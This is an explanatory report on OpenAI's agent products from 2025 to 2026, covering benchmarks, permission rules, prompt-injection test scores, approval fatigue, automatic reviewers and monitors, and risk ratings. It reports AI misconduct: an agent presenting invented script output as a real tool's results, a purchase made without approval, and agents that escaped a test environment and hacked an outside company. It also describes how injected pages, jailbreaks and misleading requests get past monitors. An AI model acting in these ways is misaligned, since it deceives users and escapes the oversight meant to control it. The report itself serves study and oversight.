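Other reviewers had more success with tasks that mostly involved reading. In MacStories' *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent*, the agent worked for an hour without interruption on 33 issues of a newsletter on a members' website. It got through 50 issues in all before further requests produced errors, probably because it had run out of context. The reviewer could process the newsletter faster through a data feed, but pointed out that many subscription sites don't offer one. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent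 handles my most annoying tasks* praised a grocery list the agent had sorted by section, checked against local prices and exported to Google Sheets. When the same reviewer ordered lunch, the agent went straight to the delivery site and asked for a login.

*AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT agent with three competitors in December 2025 on 104 everyday tasks, many of which came with files. A model graded each result, giving points for meeting requirements and subtracting points for serious mistakes. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible, so it measures how well an agent did rather than how many tasks it finished.

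| Agent | Score (maximum 1) | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 0.645 | 8.3 minutes |
| Genspark | 0.635 | 8.1 minutes |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.626 | 11.1 minutes |
| MiniMax Agent | 0.562 | 23.6 minutes |

The top three agents are too close to rank with confidence, especially since the grading model agreed with human graders only about 80% of the time. ChatGPT agent came first on work tasks and third on study tasks. Chen and colleagues highlighted the near tie because OpenAI had trained its own model specifically to use the agent's tools, yet had no clear lead over Manus and Genspark, which had built their agents on other companies' models.

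The agents had particular trouble with requirements the user implied but did not state. In one task, the user wanted slides about research articles in the style of an attached presentation. ChatGPT agent followed the style fairly well but included too few articles. In another, it kept to a $600 limit on golf equipment but ignored shaft stiffness and a picture showing the background the user wanted. The test may undervalue ChatGPT agent's browser, because the researchers removed steps such as logging in and creating accounts from the tasks they generated automatically.

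ChatGPT agent did far worse on complete freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave six AI systems projects that professionals had already been paid to do, including design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. ChatGPT agent succeeded on 1.3% of the projects, or about three of the 230 in the private test set, and would have earned $520 of a possible $143,991. Manus did best, at 2.5%. In OpenAI's internal test of professional tasks, experts had rated ChatGPT agent's work at least as good as people's in about half the cases. The freelance projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and many required drawings, sound or 3D models.

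Good agents still often fail at everyday web tasks. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a November test with 77 tasks on live websites, the best of 23 agent configurations passed 54.55%. The strongest agents lost points most often for making claims that went beyond what the page they cited supported, a fault that earlier tests had also found in deep research.

### What became of agent mode

The Information, a technology news site, reported that weekly use of ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch at four million paying subscribers, about 11% of the 35 million who then paid for ChatGPT. A few months later, the number was below one million. These figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project.

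The agent also missed some of OpenAI's internal goals, including use by 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A paid feature could not reach 10% of all weekly users, because only about 5% of those 680 million people were subscribers. OpenAI may have planned to offer the agent to free users later, or it may have meant 10% of subscribers, a goal the agent met at first but did not sustain. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

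According to The Information's source, people weren't quite sure what to use a general-purpose browser agent for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cited problems with speed, reliability and security, and criticised the name. ChatGPT could already search the web and run code without agent mode, and OpenAI already called deep research an agent, so the virtual browser was the only real difference.

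That left few reasons to choose agent mode. Ordinary ChatGPT or deep research was often enough for research, and the agent needed the user nearby to log in and approve its actions when it ran errands. Futurism's *Double Agent* had argued at launch that this made it "both too dumb and too powerful to just let loose".

About six months after the launch, The Decoder expected OpenAI to end the product and focus on specialised agents, such as one for shopping research. OpenAI did end it, but replaced it with another general agent. On its help page, OpenAI now says that ChatGPT agent "is no longer available" and directs users to ChatGPT Work for long tasks and to the cloud browser feature for websites. It has also marked the 2025 launch post as outdated.

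OpenAI's help page gives no date for the withdrawal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announce ChatGPT Work and the retirement of Atlas, a separate browser, on 9 July, but no entry from late June to the end of October covers the end of agent mode. Many subscribers found out when the option disappeared from their menus. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, staff at first treated this as a fault and suggested typing "@agent" instead. One user restored the option by narrowing the browser window, but several people later found that neither method worked. At least one person still had access after ChatGPT Work appeared, so OpenAI probably removed agent mode in stages during the summer of 2026.

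At first, the replacement could not do everything agent mode had done. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that at launch the browser worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required a login or payment. A user in the forum thread complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but go no further. For several weeks, then, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser could run fewer errands than Operator could in January 2025. On 25 August OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers sign in to some websites, so the agent could, for example, book an appointment or fill in a passport renewal form. It still had to ask before completing a reservation or payment.

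ChatGPT Work also relies less on operating web pages. In 2025, connectors could only read, so the agent had to use a browser to change anything in an account. By late 2026, some connected apps could also take actions, such as updating a calendar, and ChatGPT could use a suitable app instead of the cloud browser. Restaurant bookings changed similarly. In its launch demonstration, Operator clicked through OpenTable's website. Since August 2026, ordinary ChatGPT has shown available tables from OpenTable in the conversation, and the user selects one to book it.

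OpenAI's newer agents have many more users than ChatGPT agent had. The Next Web (2026) reported that Codex passed five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and reached about eight million by mid-July, by OpenAI's count. These figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT agent's four million, since most Codex users were programmers and OpenAI also offered Codex on free plans. More than a million people were using Codex for work other than software development.

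## When the agents had to ask permission, and how that changed

ChatGPT agent could act on live websites, as Operator did, and read private accounts, as deep research later could. OpenAI gave it most of Operator's permission rules. Over the next year, the company left more of the decisions about permission to its users. By December 2026, its newest agents could work between conversations and sign in to websites with saved passwords.

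### The rules at launch

The table gives the rules for each product when it launched in 2025, so Codex appears in its original offline form.

| Product | What it could change | What needed approval | What it refused | What the user had to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Orders, messages and accounts on live websites | The final step of a purchase, booking, message, deletion or account change | Bank transactions, share trading, decisions on job applications | Sensitive sites such as email and financial services |
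| Deep research | Nothing directly, though opening a page could send information to the site's owner | Nothing | Requests for private information about people | Nothing |
| Codex in the cloud | A copy of the user's code | Nothing during the task; the user reviewed the result | Requests for malicious software | Nothing |
| ChatGPT agent | The same as Operator, plus files on its own virtual computer | Actions with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email | Bank transfers, gambling, buying regulated goods, research into people's private data | Email, bank accounts and similar sites where the user had logged in |

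OpenAI had its agents refuse some tasks outright where it did not want to rely on the user's approval. It trained ChatGPT agent to decline transfers between a user's own accounts, for example, because the user would presumably approve the transfer but might not notice a wrong digit in the amount. It also trained the agent not to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data, and the agent passed all ten manual tests of this rule.

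Watch mode, which paused the agent when the user stopped paying attention, was stricter than a single confirmation. Once ChatGPT agent entered a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task, according to OpenAI's system card.

The AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue if the user did not answer a request for feedback, but that certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, required the user's involvement.

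### Three versions on the same tests

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent compares it with both versions of Operator on five tests, where higher scores are better. Confirmation recall, in the first row, is how often the agent asked for approval when an action needed it.

| Test | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
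| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisting attacks that leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting attacks that make the agent fetch data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent did better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions and worse on the other four tests. The biggest drop was in refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. Operator on o3 refused 98% of them and ChatGPT agent refused 89%, slightly less than the original Operator.

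The last two rows cover different kinds of data theft. In the first, the information is already in the conversation, such as a home address the user typed in for a delivery, and an attacker uses a web page to try to get the agent to pass it on. In the second, the agent has to find the information, for example by searching the user's inbox for a password reset code. ChatGPT agent fell for a third of the second kind of attack, compared with a quarter for Operator on o3. This weakness matters because OpenAI designed ChatGPT agent to gather material from many places.

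OpenAI did not explain the lower scores. Training an agent to use more tools may have made it more likely to fetch anything requested on a page, but the differences could also be partly chance. OpenAI gave no sample sizes for these tests. If each test had 100 cases, chance would be unlikely to explain the fall in refusals but could easily explain the fall from 75% to 67%. The three confirmation scores would also be too close to rank.

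The scores also depend on how OpenAI ran the tests. In May 2025, OpenAI reported confirmation rates of 92% for the first Operator and 94% for the o3 version, each more than a percentage point higher than in the July card. The o3 version scored higher both times, so their ranking seems more reliable than the exact figures.

ChatGPT agent scored much higher, at 99.5%, on a further test of irrelevant instructions and attempted data theft in its text browser. OpenAI generated the attacks for that test artificially, but based the visual browser tests on attacks devised by human testers. The human testers may have written better attacks, so the gap does not show that the text browser was safer.

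These injection figures measure the model alone. In the product, an attack also had to get past automated monitors and filters, confirmations, watch mode and the limits on the terminal's network access. If the model resisted 67 of 100 attacks and a monitor caught nine in ten of the rest, only about three would get through. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the monitor is no worse than usual at catching attacks that fooled the model. An email that looks like routine office correspondence could fool both.

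### What a 91% confirmation rate means

A long task may include several actions that need approval. If an agent asks correctly 91% of the time and each case is independent, the chance that it asks every time in a task with five such actions is 0.91⁵, or about 62%. In the other 38% of those tasks, it would take at least one action without approval. With ten such actions, the chance of asking every time falls to 39%.

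Real failures are probably not independent. An agent that doesn't realise it should ask before editing a calendar may miss every calendar change in a task and ask correctly about everything else. Failures would then be concentrated in fewer tasks. The agent would ask every time it should in more than 62% of tasks, but the other tasks would each contain several unapproved steps.

OpenAI also called the 91% an underestimate because it found that the test had counted many correct cases as failures, though it did not say how many. If half of the failures were correct cases, the true rate would be 95.5%, and the agent would ask about all five actions in about 79% of tasks.

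The agent did much better where a mistake would cost most. OpenAI separately tested three kinds of critical action:

| Critical action | How often ChatGPT agent asked first |
|---|---|
| Completing a financial transaction | 100.0% |
| Changing permissions, for example on a document in cloud storage | 100.0% |
| Sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |

An agent that asks before 99.9% of actions would ask before all five actions in 99.5% of tasks. Someone using ChatGPT agent to plan a dinner could therefore have been fairly confident that it would ask before paying for the flowers. It was more likely to change a guest list or post a message without asking.

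An agent that scores perfectly on a test set can still make mistakes on real websites, where it has to recognise for itself that a step will spend money. In early 2025, Operator bought a dozen eggs without approval, even though its instructions listed purchases among the actions that needed it.

Confirmation recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be useless. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent does not report how many of the agent's questions were unnecessary, so readers can't tell whether it asked only when it should have.

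OpenAI manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks in which it might easily share sensitive data by mistake, for example by typing personal details into an online form. The agent never did so without asking. A test this small can catch common failures but may miss rarer ones. An agent that failed one time in ten would still pass all eight tasks about 43% of the time.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

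Confirmations protect against several dangers. A user who sees the wrong item in an order can correct it, whether the agent misread the request or a hostile page misled it. OpenAI said confirmations also prevented most accidental leaks of private data by Operator, because the user could check what the agent was about to submit. They can't stop a leak that happens before the agent asks, such as when it opens a web address containing private information.

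Confirmation requests take up the user's attention. When Operator launched, Futurism argued that they undermined the idea of an agent acting on someone's behalf, because the user still had to check for mistakes. That objection is fair when the product takes ten minutes to do an errand the user could do in two, but it is weaker for a long task that ends in one important question.

The more serious problem is that people may stop checking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three bad outcomes inside OpenAI, where employees using Codex had to approve any command that needed to go beyond the sandbox. Some turned on full access, some wrote rules that approved far too much in advance, and some approved commands they did not fully understand because they lacked the expertise, were tired of reviewing, or both.

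Some advance approvals were very broad. A sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python". Because Python is a general programming language, such a command can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. When a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves the choice so that later runs can use the command without asking again, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

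Trębacz and colleagues also gave an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI, which helps explain the users' behaviour:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody had to approve anything | 9,280 |
| Codex needed approval, and an automatic reviewer gave it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| The reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

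Without the automatic reviewer, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests, which would take two hours at ten seconds each. The reviewer found a reason to refuse only about one in a hundred, so someone who had just approved ninety harmless requests would have little reason to read the next one carefully.

This evidence is about programmers at an AI company and may not apply equally to shoppers, who probably get only a few requests per task. "Buy these shoes for $80?" is also easier to judge than a line of code. But the same thing could happen to anyone who uses agents all day.

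The automatic reviewer is Codex's auto-review, which bases its decisions on what the user wanted, the security rules and the likely effect of each command. Trębacz and colleagues kept it separate from the main agent because that agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat permission rules as obstacles. In their tests, auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior, such as weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It also stopped 99.3% of injected attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the missed cases too minor to block.

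With auto-review, Codex stopped to ask a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. OpenAI also reported that auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from its staff, all of which people had approved. This is good evidence that auto-review rarely blocks requests that people would approve. It is weaker evidence of safety, because some of those people may have approved requests without reading them, and auto-review would repeat their mistakes by agreeing with them.

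Trębacz and colleagues warned against treating auto-review as a guarantee. Testers had found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss harm done inside. An agent deliberately hiding its purpose could also make a request that looked innocent.

They hoped that agents would eventually deserve the "same level of permissions as employees", but wrote in April 2026 that agents did not yet. They were writing about oversight in the "far future", which they said in a footnote might begin "as soon as late-2026".

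### From fixed rules to user settings

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it wrote that it would "continue to adjust the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. In the system card, OpenAI also said that it might revisit watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the decision to switch off memory.

Atlas, the web browser that OpenAI released in October 2025, brought agent mode to the user's own computer. The agent could work on sites where the user had already signed in, which saved them a login but gave attackers more to exploit if a prompt injection succeeded. OpenAI stopped the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions. It also made the agent pause on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching. Users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, which kept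 it away from their accounts.

The larger change came when some connected apps, the successors to ChatGPT agent's read-only connectors, began to let ChatGPT make changes directly. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, although not every account or app offers all of them:

| Setting | When ChatGPT asks |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Before reading information or making changes |
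| Allow read actions | Before making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Possibly before higher-risk actions, which it may also refuse |
| Allow all actions | Never, for the actions that the app supports |

OpenAI considers an action riskier if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email or invitation, creating or deleting a file, changing who can see a document, making a purchase, and sharing health or financial information. Operator had to confirm most of these actions in January 2025, but users can now turn some of those confirmations off.

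OpenAI limits this choice. Users can't make "Allow all actions" the default for their whole account, though it may be available for a single app or connected account. They also can't permanently approve an action that requires an additional safety review. In company-managed workspaces, employees don't get the "Always allow" button, and saved approvals never override the company's restrictions. ChatGPT sometimes refuses a sensitive action instead of asking, which protects even users who would have clicked "Allow" without reading.

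The "low-risk" setting is a sensible response to approval fatigue because it saves the user's attention for the requests that matter, but it depends on ChatGPT judging risk correctly. For example, creating a calendar entry is usually harmless, but adding guests to it sends them a message.

Companies can also build their own agents in ChatGPT, called workspace agents. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change data need a person's approval by default, but the agent's author can change this. The person who decides how often the agent asks may therefore not be the person whose work it affects.

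### Dots and work between conversations

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer and can keep working after its user closes the conversation. Watch mode would make little sense for most of this work because the user isn't present.

Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that a dot can only read when it does research nobody has requested. It can go through connected apps and run scheduled checks. In OpenAI's example of how this should work, from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks whether the shop will refund the difference. It starts a refund request only after the user approves.

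This limit prevents unwanted orders and messages, but an agent can leak private data while only reading, as happened with deep research. A dot may also have more private data to leak. Unlike ChatGPT agent at launch, it starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and learns how its user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

Users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Since December, users have also been able to follow, redirect or stop background work in an activity view, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. This helps if the user looks in time, but it can't bring back an email that a dot has already sent.

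The table compares the main rules for dots with those for ChatGPT agent.

| | ChatGPT agent at launch, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | At the user's request or on a schedule | Also unprompted, but then only to read |
| Signing in to a website | The user took over the browser and typed the password | The user can approve the use of a saved login |
| Changing things in connected apps | Not possible | Possible, within limits the user sets |
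| Memory of earlier conversations | Off | On from the start |
| Buying | The user approved the purchase | The user approves each Wallet purchase with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan |

ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved logins since 2 December 2026. The dot asks for permission, and the user checks the address and approves. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the model never sees the password if the login comes from the password manager 1Password.

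ChatGPT agent could stay signed in to websites too, and OpenAI suggested that users avoid sensitive logins or log out when finished. That advice is harder to follow with a dot, which is never really finished. One approval can give a dot access to an account for days, including while the user is asleep. If the dot opens a hostile page during that time, it may already have the access an attacker wants. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it.

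OpenAI is stricter about purchases. ChatGPT Wallet requires a new approval for each one. OpenAI launched it on 13 November for Pro subscribers in the United States and extended it to Plus subscribers there in December. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explained that after the user approves, the payment network issues a token, a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card details, so a hostile page can't trick the dot into revealing them. OpenAI also keeps a record of what the user approved, which could help settle a dispute.

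The face or fingerprint scan fixes a weakness in Operator's confirmations, which depended on the model detecting that it was about to spend money and then requesting approval. With Wallet, the dot cannot pay until the user has passed the scan, even if the model makes a mistake. The scan proves that the right person approved the purchase, but not that they read the details.

OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods, instead of being asked about each one, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). A spending limit caps the loss from a mistake but doesn't prevent the mistake. A $50 grocery limit would not have stopped Operator from placing the $31 order of eggs that its user never asked for in 2025.

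The user's permission is also not always enough for an agent to complete a purchase. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon does not let them buy on its site. Other shops may block agents by accident, and their fraud systems can cancel a purchase the user has approved. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses that want to let its agents in, and is working with fraud-detection companies to help them recognise legitimate orders.

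## How OpenAI rated the dangers of each agent

Confirmations and permission settings guard against ordinary accidents, such as an unwanted order or a leaked email. OpenAI covers much larger harms in a separate policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A deleted home folder is far below that threshold, so users can't judge from a reassuring rating whether to trust an agent with their files.

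### The levels and the April 2025 revision

When OpenAI released Operator and deep research, it rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rewrote the scheme on 15 April 2025.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
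| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A score of Medium or below with safeguards in place | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | A score of High or below with safeguards in place | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards |

OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because they had played no part in its practical decisions. It also stopped retesting a model with its safeguards in place to see whether the capability score had fallen, a method it now called flawed. It now rates what the model could do without safeguards and judges the safeguards separately. A High rating therefore no longer rules out a release. The decision depends on the quality of the safeguards, so the rule is not necessarily looser.

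OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it decided persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm. It made nuclear and radiological threats a "research category", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement remained a full category. OpenAI rates a model High in this category if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The other two parts, autonomous replication and long-range autonomy, became research categories. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. Long-range autonomy is its ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

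After April 2025, OpenAI did not separately rate a model's ability to work alone for a long time, which is what sets an agent apart from a chatbot. OpenAI said it did not yet understand the risk well enough to set thresholds. If a model has this ability and is rated High or Critical in another category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends a decision. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must say publicly that it is relaxing them, stay more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

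### Operator and deep research under the old rules

OpenAI concluded that CUA, the model behind Operator, posed no more risk than GPT-4o, the model it was developed from. This is easy to believe, because CUA had trouble with exact text and did poorly on the Bitcoin wallet test.

Deep research scored Medium in all four categories, the highest score that still allowed a release. It was the first model OpenAI rated Medium in cybersecurity. The evidence for that rating came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately weak system and find hidden text. Even in an OpenAI estimate that counted attempts tainted by solutions published online, deep research fell short of High.

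OpenAI found that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would count as High, and the company expected them to reach that level soon. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for autonomy because it could complete well-specified coding tasks, but it did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research.

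The case for the persuasion rating was weaker. Deep research wrote impressive arguments, but OpenAI thought that anyone running a mass propaganda campaign would choose a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. OpenAI was already rethinking how to measure persuasion two months before it removed the category.

### The late system card

OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. For those 23 days, outside researchers had no detailed results to examine. The objection to this delay is that a safety report is most useful before people start using a product. This one also contained new information, namely the first Medium rating in cybersecurity and the warning about biology.

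OpenAI said it had finished its safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch. It then used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing of selected risks. This extra testing is a fair reason to publish a fuller report later in the month, but not to withhold the results OpenAI already had on 2 February. In its revised framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about major releases but sets no deadline.

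### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

o3, the basis of codex-1 and the second version of Operator, was among the first models that OpenAI assessed under the revised framework, and it was below High in all three categories. Three months later, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI classified as High in biology, as Fortune (2025) reported.

A model rates High in this category if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. Each recent gain looked minor, but OpenAI believed that a series of them could take a model over the threshold.

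This reasoning addresses a weakness in any system of thresholds. If a company compares each new model only with the last one, it may never see a jump large enough to change the rating, however much the models have improved in total.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, provided some of the strongest evidence of a gain. Eight members of its AI group tested a version of the agent that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They found that it roughly matched o3 on most tasks but did better when it had to find and combine many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

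The test had only ten questions, and an agent no better than o3 would have answered four or more correctly about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made the gap look larger than it would have on a random selection. The result does fit the agent's design, since OpenAI had built it to do the same kind of reading as deep research. Two of SecureBio's other tests were of little use because, during the testing period, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. It scored below o3 on them.

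In another task, the agent could not install or run a specialised biology tool. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. This behaviour makes the agent less useful to an attacker, who might waste time on invented results, but it would also mislead an honest scientist.

OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted agent. They found its knowledge close to an expert's and thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the agent's errors could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work.

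### The biology safeguards

Before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe to release because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. For ChatGPT agent, it relied on safeguards instead.

First, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give only general answers on research that could be useful to both medicine and attackers. Experienced testers with doctorates related to biosafety then tried to get around this training. On a set of their hardest prompts, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini.

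Two automatic filters also checked the conversation. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, the monitor, which decided whether the content was dangerous. OpenAI measured both filters by recall, the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Filter | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
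|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | Dangerous biological help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the two filters' errors were independent, together they would catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838). The monitor's test was harder than normal use because it included attacks that had got past an earlier version. The filters also checked the user's messages, the agent's use of tools and the final answer, so they had several chances to catch a problem, though a disguise that works on one check may also work on the next.

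About a third of what the monitor flagged in its test was acceptable. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless work, and accepted this to catch more of the dangerous cases.

OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, which would give the company time to detect and ban the account. Its main worry was a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on many requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole defence. But it also found ChatGPT agent more resistant than other models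 it had tested comparably.

OpenAI also ran an experiment in which people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous biological agents. They took one with ChatGPT agent and the other with only search engines and other ordinary resources. The average score on one subject was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other subject 36.9% with it and 37.8% without.

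OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. On the first subject, the results are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 15 percentage points. Participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so their scores are weak evidence of how much the model could have helped them without those safeguards.

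*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. It also listed open questions that the safeguards' success would depend on.

### No clear gain in cybersecurity or self-improvement

ChatGPT agent had a terminal, a browser and access to private accounts, but these tools did not make it noticeably better at hacking than o3. With twelve attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, it did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini at college level and slightly worse at high-school and professional levels.

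OpenAI also built two simulated networks for the models to attack, one of them based on a small online shop. All three models failed at both attacks when they worked unaided and when they were given a rough plan. They succeeded only when OpenAI gave them part of the solution code.

In tests of self-improvement, ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models at reproducing published AI research or changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's code. OpenAI rated it below High in cybersecurity and took precautions only in biology.

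### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

High ratings soon became normal for OpenAI's models. The next month, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High rating in biology and chemistry as ChatGPT agent. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. By May, it was applying both ratings to GPT-5.5 Instant, which belongs to a line of faster models.

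| Model | Released | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CUA (Operator) | January 2025 | No added risk over GPT-4o |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium in all four old categories |
| o3 (basis of codex-1 and the later Operator) | April 2025 | Below High in all three new categories |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High in cybersecurity |
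| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out in August tests |

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, met this definition. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

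By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part, and that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks while it isolated its test environments and added monitoring. Astra had no part in the attack. Sol's cybersecurity rating was only High, so a model can cause serious trouble without reaching Critical.

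The revised framework gave little guidance at this point. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In April 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Under new rules, if staff could not show within 30 minutes that a security alert was false, OpenAI would stop the process that had caused it. The company estimated that the extra monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

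OpenAI tightened security rather than halt all work on Astra, and released the model in September. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI had decided Astra needed extra safeguards during development as well as at release. The framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models, so OpenAI was acting before it had proof, as it had with ChatGPT agent.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

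Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it that day.

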